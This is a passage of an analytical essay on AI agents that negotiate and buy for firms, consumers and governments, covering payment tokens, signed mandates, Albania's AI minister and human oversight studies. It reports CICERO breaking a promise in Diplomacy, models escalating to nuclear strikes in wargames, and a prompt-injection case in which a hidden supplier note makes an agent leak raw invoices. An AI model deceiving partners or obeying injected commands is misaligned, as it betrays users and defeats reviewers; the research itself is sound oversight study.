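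Suppliers seem to have liked the system. More than 80 percent called it straightforward, according to ASCM, and they appreciated considering offers at their own pace. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* cites a Bloomberg report that about 75 percent preferred the chatbot to a human negotiator. Suppliers who depend on Walmart's orders have a reason to speak well of its software, but the preference is plausible because a small firm may find it easier to refuse a chatbot than a buyer on the phone. A firm that likes the process may still end up with a lower price.

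### What large buyers have automated since

Firms have extended this kind of software to larger contracts, but they disclose less about the results. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, from MIT's centre for transport and logistics (CTL), describes several cases. At the shipping company Maersk, a human expert approves the final agreement. The telecom companies Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom used partly autonomous systems to negotiate maintenance and operations contracts. MIT CTL reports significant savings at Vodafone but gives no figure. Walmart now lets AI settle restocking terms for cheap, frequently bought goods without human approval.

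These firms seem to keep approval steps where a mistake would be expensive and drop them where checking would cost more than it saved. Pactum's customers can set different limits for each region or type of purchase. The software records every offer and passes anything outside those limits to a person. This gives the buying firm a good deal of control, if the product works as advertised. The supplier can only make a counteroffer or refuse.

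The Maersk case also suggests that such software could shift bargaining power over time. MIT CTL reports that the software got better prices after more rounds of negotiation with the same supplier. A small supplier may negotiate with Maersk only once a year and with no other company of that size, while Maersk can keep a record of every concession each supplier has made. If a supplier refused twice last year and then conceded 2 percent, Maersk has a reason to have the software ask a third time this year.

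Automation also makes it easier to invite other suppliers to bid. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* reports that new bidders often suspect they were invited only to pressure the existing supplier into lowering its price. If they are right, the buyer gains leverage from bids it never intends to accept, and the new bidders waste their time. They may eventually stop replying, which would weaken the buyer's threat to switch suppliers.

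### How an agent pays with somebody's card

A consumer's agent has to work with a payment system built for people. In 2025, OpenAI offered Instant Checkout, which let ChatGPT users tap "Buy" and confirm the order, delivery and payment details. The company scrapped it in March 2026. Global News reports that it was prone to errors and that OpenAI's fees discouraged merchants from joining.

OpenAI began rolling out a replacement, ChatGPT Wallet, on 13 November 2026. It works with the company's personal agents, called dots, and is open only to adults in the United States who pay for ChatGPT Pro and hold an eligible card. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* describes how a purchase works. Suppose the bicycle buyer uses it:

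1. She adds her card once and asks the agent to find a bicycle.
2. The agent fills a basket. She sees the bicycle, the total price and the card it will charge.
3. She approves the purchase with her face or fingerprint, which creates a record of what she authorised.
4. The card network issues a *payment token*, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date.
5. The agent pays the shop with the token, and the network charges her real card.

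Neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card number, and the cardholder keeps the card's usual protection in eligible disputes, such as those over defective goods. The shop still sets the price and handles returns.

A token can also limit what the agent spends. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes single-use payment permissions "set with allowances", which are part of the Agentic Commerce Protocol, the standard that OpenAI and Stripe published in 2025. If the buyer approves $60, the agent can't use the same permission to spend $79 or to buy a second bicycle. Like Kasbah's price floors, this limit doesn't depend on a language model following its instructions. But a token doesn't protect the buyer from a bad choice, such as a bicycle of the wrong size, unless she notices it before approving.

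Meta's shopping agent, Muse, pays with single-use cards from Link, a Stripe wallet that requires a biometric check for every purchase. In October 2026, Walmart announced *Agent Profiles*, which let customers register each agent separately on their Walmart accounts. The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* reports that customers can require approval for every purchase, which is the default, or let the agent buy alone up to a limit, such as $50, $100 or $200.

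| System | Who approves a purchase | Spending limit | How to stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Wallet | The user, every time | Planned, for purchases approved in advance | Refuse the purchase |
| Link | The user, every time | A maximum that varies by user and agent | Disconnect it, which also cancels its unused cards |
| Walmart Agent Profiles | The user, unless she sets a limit | Chosen by the user | Delete its profile |

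The effect of a spending limit depends on what it covers. A limit of $100 per order would still allow ten orders of $90, while a limit of $100 a month would not. Limits set separately for each agent also add up, as some Kasbah users found in 1996.

UA.News' *Walmart launches Agent Gateway for AI agent shopping* reports that customers can also use Walmart's ordinary returns procedure when an agent does something they didn't expect. This is less useful for fresh food that has already spoiled than for durable goods such as a toaster.

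### Permission signed in advance

When a buyer isn't there to approve a purchase, the shop and the bank need other evidence that she wanted it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides this with *signed mandates*, which state the terms she approved and carry a digital signature. The signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and it stops matching if anyone changes the text, so the bank can check that the buyer approved these exact terms. Google launched the protocol in September 2025 with more than 60 companies and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets standards for secure sign-in.

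The AP2 specification links two mandates, a *Checkout Mandate* for what the agent is buying and a *Payment Mandate* for the payment. When the buyer is present, she approves a finished basket. As the payments company Eco explains, the agent sends the signed Payment Mandate for verification and receives a payment credential in return. It then gives the shop that credential and the Checkout Mandate. The shop checks that the basket matches the one it created and takes the payment. Each mandate also produces a receipt, which either side can use in a dispute.

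A buyer who will be absent signs *open* mandates beforehand, which set conditions such as which shops the agent may use and which items it may buy. Worldline, another payments company, gives the example of a customer who tells an agent to buy a limited-edition pair of trainers from one shop as soon as they go on sale, provided they cost less than €250. The agent can then buy them while she is asleep.

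According to its documentation, AP2 is meant to answer three questions: whether the user permitted the purchase (authorization), whether the agent's request reflects what she really wanted (authenticity), and who is responsible if something goes wrong (accountability). Signed mandates answer the first question well but the second only partly. If the agent drafts the conditions from a conversation and misunderstands the user, she may sign conditions that don't match what she wanted.

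The conditions can also affect the price. The customer in Worldline's example has named a single shop, so her agent can't buy elsewhere for less. If the shop could read her €250 limit before setting its price, it could charge €249, much as sellers exploited disclosed budgets in the simulations by Zhu and colleagues. A mandate that proves to the bank that a purchase is within the limit should therefore hide the limit from the shop.

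Disputes will test the third question. A Visa executive told Fortune (2026) that the company would handle them by essentially the same rules as any other purchase, asking whether the customer intended to buy and whether the merchant processed the sale correctly. If an agent picks the wrong bicycle and its owner approves it without looking closely, both answers could be yes, and the record would help the shop more than the buyer.

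### Shops that refuse agents

An agent can compare only the shops that allow it access. In September 2026, Amazon blocked Meta's Muse from its site after first asking Meta to keep it away. Users who tried to shop there with Muse saw a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*. Amazon has also moved to restrict agents from Google and OpenAI, and in 2025 it sued Perplexity over a shopping agent.

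Amazon has some reasonable objections to Meta's Muse AI agent. According to SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace*, Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves in the requests they send, and Muse didn't. Amazon also worried that Muse could see customers' account pages and purchase histories. Meta says Muse can't see passwords or payment methods, but this doesn't address the concern about purchase histories. SC Media reports that Meta is working on stronger data protection.

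But Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep agents out. It made $20 billion from advertising services in the third quarter of 2026, and shoppers who rely on agents may see fewer paid listings, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026). Walmart (2025) said that agents may respond less to the images it uses in marketing to provoke an emotional response. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the block as part of a wider fight over who controls the relationship with the customer.

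Amazon's own agent gives buyers much less help comparing offers. Its Buy for Me feature completes purchases on other retailers' websites, but at its launch in 2025 it did so only for products that Amazon didn't sell directly (Vorniceanu, 2026). A shopper who relied on it would not have seen rivals' offers for products that Amazon sold itself.

A buyer can still check Amazon herself despite the block, but comparing prices takes more of her time. Suppose her agent finds a bicycle for $60, and there is a one-in-four chance that Amazon sells the same one for $52. Otherwise Amazon is no cheaper. Checking would save her $2 on average, but if it takes ten minutes and she values her time at $20 an hour, those minutes are worth $3.33 to her, so it makes sense to buy at $60 without looking. Her agent could have checked at almost no cost if it had access. If shops match each other's offers, she also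 loses the chance to use a $52 offer to bring down the $60 price.

When a shop blocks an agent, the shop loses that sale too. A small shop that relies on agents to bring it customers could hardly afford this, but many of Amazon's customers go straight to its site. Agents also make so few purchases that Amazon can wait. The block is likely to have little effect on Amazon's total sales, according to TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent*. If agents became the usual way to shop, Amazon would lose many more sales by refusing them.

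Walmart's *Agent Gateway* lets approved agents search its catalogue and buy directly. CNA's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* reports that Walmart can block agents that break its rules. Walmart says that agents see the same prices as people. If it keeps to this, an agent won't be charged more for identifying itself, but it also can't get a discount through patience or skill.

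Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that websites may also block agents unintentionally and that fraud systems may reject legitimate purchases. OpenAI wants sites to recognise *Web Bot Auth*, which lets software sign its requests to prove who sent them. This would help a shop distinguish a customer's agent from a thief's, but it would also make it easier to exclude a particular company's agents, so better identification alone won't ensure that shops accept agents.

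### How much agents buy

Agents still complete very few purchases. Etailment's *Uber Eats* (2026), citing company figures, reports that people booked four Uber rides and placed 500 Uber Eats orders through agents in the busy week around Halloween 2026. Uber handled about 320 million rides and orders that week, so agents accounted for fewer than two in every million. TechRadar's *Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb say AI agents aren't taking off* reports that the delivery company DoorDash counted several hundred agent orders and that Airbnb's chief executive called agents' share of bookings negligible.

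The companies may be missing some purchases, because an agent that uses an ordinary website without identifying itself can look like a person. But the undercount would have to be enormous to change the conclusion that agents make few purchases. Uber's figures also cover a purchase on which an agent can save little time. Booking a ride in the app takes about 50 seconds, which is worth 28 cents to somebody who values her time at $20 an hour. An agent could save much more time for somebody who would otherwise spend a week comparing insurance policies, so four rides are weak evidence about demand for agents that do that work.

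Forecasts for shopping are also modest. The research company eMarketer estimates that agents will complete $1.44 billion of online retail sales in the United States in 2026 and $1.76 billion in 2028, according to Digiday. By comparison, Amazon's online stores sold $68.5 billion in goods in a single quarter. Digiday's figure of $2.17 trillion for 2030 is almost certainly a misprint for $2.17 billion, because that is what two more years of growth at the forecast 11 percent would produce.

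AI already influences where people look more than where they buy. PYMNTS found that 45 percent of consumers who shop with AI had bought from a retailer that was new to them. Yet among those who use AI for research they once did on Amazon, more than half still complete the purchase there. An assistant that never buys anything can therefore still give its user better alternatives, but it could also steer her. Eight in ten merchants expect to pay commissions on sales made through agents, although Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI doesn't yet take a cut of Wallet purchases.

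### Why one survey finds 31 percent and another 6

Surveys disagree about how many people would let an agent buy things without their approval. In an Okta survey reported by Digiday, 31 percent of consumers said they were very or rather likely to let an AI agent complete a purchase without their reviewing it first, while 67 percent said they were unlikely to, including 41 percent who wouldn't do it at all. PYMNTS found that more than half of consumers would let an agent search and compare products, but only 6 percent would let one make a purchase on its own.

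The wording probably explains part of the gap. Okta's figure includes people who were only "rather likely" to agree. Among early adopters of the technology, 62 percent said they were likely to agree but only 42 percent chose "very likely", so about a third of those counted as likely gave the weaker answer. "Without reviewing it first" also suggests that the customer has at least asked for the item, while "on its own" could mean that the agent decides what to buy and when. The two surveys may also have reached different kinds of people, and willingness varies a great deal between groups, as the early adopters show.

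Neither publisher is neutral. Okta sells software that controls who can access accounts, and it benefits if companies worry about what agents are allowed to do. PYMNTS covers the payments industry, whose members want to know what would persuade customers to use agents. These interests may affect which questions the surveys include and which results appear in the headline, though they don't make either figure wrong.

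A larger problem is that respondents have to imagine the purchase. One may think of $12 dishwasher tablets and another of an $800 flight. They risk nothing by answering, and most have probably never used a buying agent. In the chip-trading experiment by Zhu, Thain and colleagues, far more players used the delegate when it was the only help available than later said they would choose it. People's behavior depends on the available alternatives and the default setting.

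Walmart will soon be able to collect better evidence by recording how many customers turn off per-purchase approval, what limits they choose, and how many turn approval back on after an agent buys the wrong thing.

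## Governments: simulated diplomacy, purchasing and dealings with citizens

Shopping agents have completed some real purchases, though few. Evidence about governments is harder to find. Researchers have had AI models play diplomats and wartime leaders in games, and Albania has announced that AI will help run its public purchasing, but no government appears to have let an AI agent negotiate a treaty.

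### Games of diplomacy and war

Meta's CICERO (2022) was an early sign that software could negotiate with people in ordinary language. It played *Diplomacy*, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe and make private deals before they all move at once. A planning program chose its moves and a language model wrote its messages. In 40 online games against people, CICERO scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than once. Meta had trained it to be largely honest, but *AI Deception* (Park et al., 2024) describes a game in which it promised to defend England in the North Sea after planning an attack there with Germany. The rules of *Diplomacy* don't make promises binding, so a player who breaks one loses only the trust of a few opponents until the game ends.

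*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024) describes a game with no human players. Language models ran eight fictional countries, and each turn they chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. Another model described the consequences. All five models tested escalated to some degree, in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons.

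Those models are now old, and their behaviour also depended on how people set them up. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple changes that needed no technical skill greatly reduced escalation in a wargame from an earlier study, and concludes that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. This is reassuring for a government that sets up its own agent carefully, but that government can't see how the other side has set up its agent.

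In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. They could bluff by signalling one intention and then doing something else. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon. No model gave in or withdrew, although some reduced the level of violence. Threats led opponents to escalate more often than to comply.

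Because people did not play the same games, it is hard to say how much of this came from the models and how much from the rules. A game about a nuclear crisis may lead any player towards nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a different game, a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts broadly agreed but differed significantly on particular actions. The games also gave the models more authority than a real leader has, because no general or cabinet could refuse an order.

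Payne's paper also cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, which suggest that automation may make nuclear threats more credible because it leaves people less control. This is Schelling's argument about binding oneself. But a state that automates its threats risks a war that nobody can call off, so a human approval step is worth keeping even if it weakens the state's bargaining position.

Governments are more likely to begin by asking models for advice. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios and found that some recommended escalation much more often than others. The models also often recommended less forceful action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. Two governments that consult the same model about the same crisis may therefore get different advice, and neither would know what advice the other received.

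### Treaties that a parliament has to ratify

A move in a game takes effect as soon as the player makes it, but a minister who signs a treaty usually still needs a parliament to ratify it. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described such negotiations as a *two-level game*, in which negotiators bargain with each other and with their own side at home.

Suppose two countries are dividing a yearly catch of 100,000 tonnes of fish. The first country's parliament will ratify any treaty that gives it at least 45,000 tonnes, and the second country's parliament insists on at least 40,000. So the first country can get anything from 45,000 to 60,000. If its parliament demands 55,000, its negotiators can cite that demand to refuse anything less. But if the second parliament also raises its demand, to 50,000, no treaty can satisfy both.

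An agent that negotiates treaties would therefore have to predict ratification votes. If a treaty would be worth 100 to a country and has a 60 percent chance of ratification, its expected value is 60. A treaty worth 80 with a 90 percent chance has an expected value of 72. A simulation that ends at the signature would rank the first treaty higher. The vote may also come months later, after an election.

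Fixed lists of moves also leave out drafting, in which diplomats sometimes choose a vague phrase on purpose so that each government can defend it at home. The crisis games resemble a military emergency more closely than treaty talks, because in an emergency a few leaders may have to choose quickly among a few options without a vote. The games are therefore better evidence about the advice a model might give in a crisis than about how well it would negotiate a fishing treaty.

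### Albania's virtual minister

Albania's Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online services portal. AKSHI, the state's IT agency, built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a minister for public procurement, the state's purchase of goods and services. The opposition protested and boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament (Fortune, 2025).

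Rama promised tenders completely free of corruption. According to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026), he also said that Diella would process data and give quick answers, but that the government was not delegating final decisions to it. A month after Diella's presentation, DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) found that Diella was still an avatar greeting portal users with simple answers.

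Progress on procurement has been slow. El País (Uruguay)'s *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* reports that in September 2026 the head of Albania's procurement agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was "still in development" and that the team had only just finished writing the technical specifications. On 17 November, Rama announced a second system, Gjoni. Kokonozi (2026) confirms the date in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*. In Rama's speech, which the government's media agency, MIA, published as *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, he said work on the new electronic procurement system was ready to begin.

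| Task | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Answering citizens' questions on e-Albania | In use |
| Collecting a bidder's documents from more than 40 public registers | Announced |
| Supervising specifications, price ceilings and the evaluation of bids | Announced, with people making the decisions |
| Gjoni's work on a range of procurement processes | Announced |

Nobody can yet judge whether Diella reduces corruption or gets better prices. Rama said that the share of Albanian procurement procedures negotiated directly, without competition, fell from 31 percent in 2012 to 2.4 percent last year. Diella cannot explain that improvement, because it did not exist for most of the period and the new system had not been built by the end of it.

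### Who answers for Diella

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked Albania's Constitutional Court to strike down parts of the two presidential decrees that gave Rama responsibility for setting up and running the virtual minister, Diella. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. It found that Diella is a software platform with no legal personality and that the decrees did not make it a member of the cabinet, as Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports. Two weeks after Diella's launch, AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* had said much the same about its place in government.

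The court held that the decrees were not general rules it could review in this way, and that the members lacked standing to bring a dispute over the division of powers. Two judges dissented and would have struck down the provisions, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

The court also set out conditions for using AI in public administration. Technology cannot create or transfer legal powers, and the official who holds a power remains accountable for what AI systems do under it, according to 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026). Officials must supervise the system and be able to suspend it if somebody may have tampered with its data. These conditions cover much of what human control requires, though the policy scholar Ben Green doubts that people can provide the supervision such rules require.

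It may still be hard to tell which official answers for a mistake. Suppose a tender gives up to 60 points for price and 40 for quality. The cheapest bid gets all 60 price points, and more expensive bids get proportionally fewer. Firm A bids €1 million and deserves 36 points for quality, while firm B bids €900,000 and deserves 24. Firm A should win by 90 points to 84. If an AI system overrates firm B's well-written plan by eight points, B wins by 92 to 90. The official who signs the contract has the formal authority, but she sees a plausible score and has little reason to read both plans again, so the system has effectively made the choice.

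A losing bidder has a much stronger reason to check the process than the official who signs off on it. Rama says anyone with concerns will be able to check every page of the process manually, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*. This could be a better safeguard than the official's signature if the losing bidder can see why the winner got its quality points and has time to challenge the result before the contract begins.

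### Corruption before the bids arrive

IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. The agency's director and her deputy were under house arrest by February 2026. The tender for developing Diella was not among those under suspicion, and no court had convicted anyone when 24 Orë's *OCCRP* (2026) summarised the case. There is no evidence that anyone used Diella to commit fraud.

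The allegations still show what an AI evaluator could miss. According to El País, they include the kidnapping and intimidation of a technology entrepreneur to make him withdraw from a tender. A system that compares the remaining bids would treat the tender as an ordinary contest with one fewer bidder. It might detect that the same few firms keep winning, but people would have to investigate why.

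Diella told parliament that it had no relatives to favour and no friends to give contracts to. That removes at most one source of bias. Officials still decide what the state needs, and if they write a specification that only one firm can meet, they determine the winner before any software scores the bids. Whoever runs the system can also change how it scores them, so an honest tender depends on the agency as well as the model.

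### Public buyers have less room to haggle

Walmart's supplier chatbot has no obvious public-sector counterpart, and procurement law is one likely reason. Under European Union rules, which Albania is adopting as it prepares to join, a public buyer in an ordinary open tender can't negotiate bids after receiving them. Every bidder has to compete on the same terms. An agent that negotiated a discount with one bidder in a private chat would break those rules.

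A public buyer can gain more by attracting additional bidders than by haggling. Suppose each firm's cost of supplying a city's bicycles is equally likely to be anything from €80,000 to €120,000, and the firms undercut one another until only one is left. The city pays about €106,700 on average with two bidders and about €93,300 with five. If only one firm bids, it can charge the city's maximum price.

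Rama said that 23 percent of Albanian contracts in 2025 had a single bidder, compared with 32.3 percent in the EU. His plan to collect bidders' documents automatically could bring in firms that now find the paperwork too expensive. Attracting them may be the most useful thing Diella does for prices, although it wouldn't help if they joined an existing cartel. But a mistake in one of the registers could count against a firm in every tender, so firms would need a quick way to correct errors.

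### More applications than an office can read

People were using software to flood government agencies with comments before language models became common. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its rules for internet providers. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had submitted about 7.7 million of them with automated software.

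Language models make such comments harder to spot because they can word each one differently. In 2019, Max Weiss, then a student, used GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance for people on low incomes. They made up 55 percent of the comments the government's website received. People who tried to tell them from genuine comments did no better than guessing. Weiss then told the government what he had done and withdrew the comments.

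The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) faced a similar problem with research grants. In July 2025, it announced it would accept no more than six applications a year from any lead researcher, after one had submitted more than 40 in a single round. It linked the problem to AI tools and said it would not consider applications substantially developed by AI. The limit is easier to enforce than that ban, because NIH only has to count applications. It also has little effect on most researchers, since few had been submitting more than six a year.

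A benefits office couldn't copy this limit so easily. A researcher has no right to a grant, but a claimant may be entitled to a decision on each claim. If she has seven genuine reasons to appeal, refusing to read the seventh denies her a legal right. Public comments can be handled in bulk, unlike housing benefit claims, because officials are supposed to weigh the arguments rather than count the people making them. An office could group a million similar comments and answer their shared argument once.

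These cases show that software can produce many applications and comments, but none measures how much AI agents have increased the total number of claims or appeals. To find out, an office would have to compare its caseload before and after agents became common, and allow for other causes such as a recession. It would also need to record how many claims succeed. If appeals double and the same share succeed, agents are probably helping people with good cases who previously gave up. If appeals double but the success rate halves, the office is handling twice as many appeals while the same number succeed.

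### A principal that is also an agent

A government's authority comes from its voters, so officials who delegate to an AI agent are passing on power that voters delegated to them. If a minister writes the agent's mandate to help a friend, the agent may follow it exactly and still fail the public, and giving the minister more control over the agent would make this worse.

Voters also have less reason to check an agent's purchases than a bicycle buyer does. If a government's agent overpays by €1 million in a country of 2.3 million people, the average cost is about 43 cents each, and hardly anybody would spend an afternoon reading a contract for that. Scrutiny therefore falls to auditors, journalists and losing bidders.

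Secrecy makes negotiations harder to oversee, but a city that publishes its reservation price, even after the negotiations end, may weaken its position next time. If it buys bicycles every three years and the records show it would have paid €500 each, bidders will start the next round near €500. The city could give an auditor the full record immediately and publish it once the figures are out of date. This protects its bargaining position, but voters would have to trust the auditor until then.

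When voters replace a government, the new one usually inherits the old one's contracts. Suppose an agent buys a 15-year service starting at €1 million a year and accepts a clause that raises the price by 3 percent annually. The clause adds about €3.6 million over the whole contract but only about €180,000 in the first four years, so the government that signed it may have left office before anybody notices the extra cost.

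An AI agent could also help prevent such mistakes, particularly in a small country whose ministry has three lawyers facing a supplier's thirty. It could read every draft overnight, find the 3 percent clause and calculate its cost. A lawyer could then check the clause in a few minutes. If the agent also had authority to accept terms, the lawyers would have to check everything it might have conceded, which would use up much of the time saved.

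Speed is a weaker argument for letting agents make binding offers. If parliament needs three months to debate a treaty, saving a week of negotiation makes little difference. A week would matter a great deal in a military crisis, but speed is also dangerous there. In 2023 work on nuclear deterrence that *AI Arms and Influence* discusses, James Johnson warns that AI could leave leaders less time to decide and make each side's signals harder for the other to interpret. A small state could use an agent to prepare its options quickly and give its ministers the extra time to think.

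## Can people supervise agents that act for them?

Albania's Constitutional Court wants officials to supervise the AI systems they use, and Walmart lets customers approve every purchase their agents make. Both safeguards work only if people notice when something is wrong. In experiments, people often miss problems, and they seem to get worse at noticing them as the number of requests grows.

### Being in the loop and being in control

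The phrase *meaningful human control* comes from the debate over weapons that select and attack targets without further human help. Many scholars and policymakers endorsed the idea before anybody had worked out what it required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two conditions. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. *Tracing* requires that somebody can follow the outcome back to at least one person who helped design or operate the system and who understands what it can do.

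Suppose an agent finds a $50 bicycle with its serial number filed off. The buyer never mentioned stolen goods, but an agent that tracked her reasons would reject the bicycle. Tracing would fail if she assumed that the agent checked for theft, the provider assumed that she would check, and nobody realised that neither the agent nor the buyer was checking.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deny that being "in the loop" is enough for control. A person who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but she may have too little information or too few options to control anything.

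The four abilities that make up human control over a deal fit this standard fairly well. Setting the aim gives the agent reasons to track, and being able to see and stop its actions lets the principal step in when it tracks them badly. A remedy usually depends on tracing, because she needs somebody to complain to. But she can formally have all four abilities and her control can still fail the standard, for instance if she gets a full log she can't understand.

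The standard's account of whose reasons count fits commerce less well. An army and its weapons designers are roughly on the same side, but a shopping agent's provider may want a commission that costs the buyer money. Wanting a commission is hardly a moral reason, so the agent presumably shouldn't track it, even though the provider helps design and deploy the agent.

### Overseers who trust the machine

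*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and discount evidence against it. It can lead to an *omission error*, as when the bicycle buyer overlooks a cracked frame in a photo because her agent didn't mention it. It can also lead to a *commission error*, as when she buys a small frame on the agent's advice although she knows she needs a large one.

In a 1999 flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues, people with an automated aid missed 41 percent of the problems it failed to flag, while people without one missed 3 percent, according to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence that people also over-rely on newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis. The size of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

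Many laws nevertheless treat a human overseer as a safeguard. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. An agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by having an official sign each one.

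Green argues that even officials who are free to disagree with an algorithm use that freedom badly. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants, and their overrides tended to increase detention and worsen racial disparities. So people may trust a system too much in one setting and too little in another. Green adds that requiring oversight can itself do harm, because it makes a faulty system look acceptable and shifts the blame to whoever was supposed to catch its errors.

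Green's evidence mostly concerns predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. An overseer can't look up the right answer and may not learn it for years, whereas a bicycle buyer can see at once that her agent has chosen a child's bicycle. Green also reports one evaluation, of a child welfare system in Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. He concludes that agencies should have to show that their form of oversight works before they rely on it. The same test suits approval steps for agents, and it is easy to run by planting some bad requests and counting how many of them people approve.

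### What people approve

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to each judge 12 requests from agents handling email, documents or purchasing. Half the requests broke the user's instructions, sometimes in ways that only the earlier steps revealed. In one example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. A hidden command in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only that last step has no reason to refuse.

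| What reviewers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information clearly seems to help. It is less certain that stating the combined effect helps beyond showing the log, because only 20 people used each display. After adjustment, stating the effect had an estimated benefit of 7.9 percentage points, but the data are compatible with anything from a 20-point benefit to a 4-point harm. Even with the best display, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Their task was also easy, because they made only a dozen decisions and half the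 requests were unsafe. Someone whose agent is right 95 percent of the time has much less reason to stay alert.

People catch an agent's mistakes more easily when something visibly fails. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily spotted faulty work when a check failed. When a defect passed the available checks, they often missed it and remained highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others misread evidence of the defect. A bad deal is usually closer to a defect that passes the checks. When the bicycle arrives and works, the buyer has no sign that she paid $15 too much.

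Supervising an agent that uses the web has some benefits. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants did eight tasks alone and watched OpenAI's Operator agent do another eight, on pages with manipulative designs. Letting the playback continue counted as approval. Hossain and colleagues report that overseeing the agent helped people avoid the manipulation but narrowed their attention and added to their mental load. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a display of agents' steps that helped people find errors faster but, as Hossain and colleagues report, also made them more confident when they were wrong.

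### A dangerous command after fifty harmless ones

The largest test comes from Anthropic, which wanted to replace the approval step in its programming agent, Claude Code. By default, the agent used to ask permission before each action. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent while a vendor secretly changed one permission prompt to request a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of such commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Researchers call this decline *approval fatigue*.

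An automated check, which uses a separate AI system to judge each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. People caught 6 of the 116 it missed, so adding human review would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

The testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own files or money, because they worked in an environment built for the study, where no mistake could hurt them. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from the rest, for example by clicking faster. And Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, since it reports that business customers who use the automated check complete about 25 percent more units of work. But the refusal rate was only 13.6 percent, so even if people refused three times as often when their own property was at risk, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

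Anthropic also reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts in Claude Code. This figure alone is weak evidence about whether they pay attention, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent. The test with planted commands is much better evidence because it shows what people do when they should refuse.

An automated check that is good at blocking destructive commands may not detect a poor deal. Paying $79 for a bicycle worth $60 destroys nothing, and the user may have permitted it. If the agent's provider also runs the check, it is unlikely to stop the agent from favouring sellers who pay the provider a commission.

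### How supervision changes with experience

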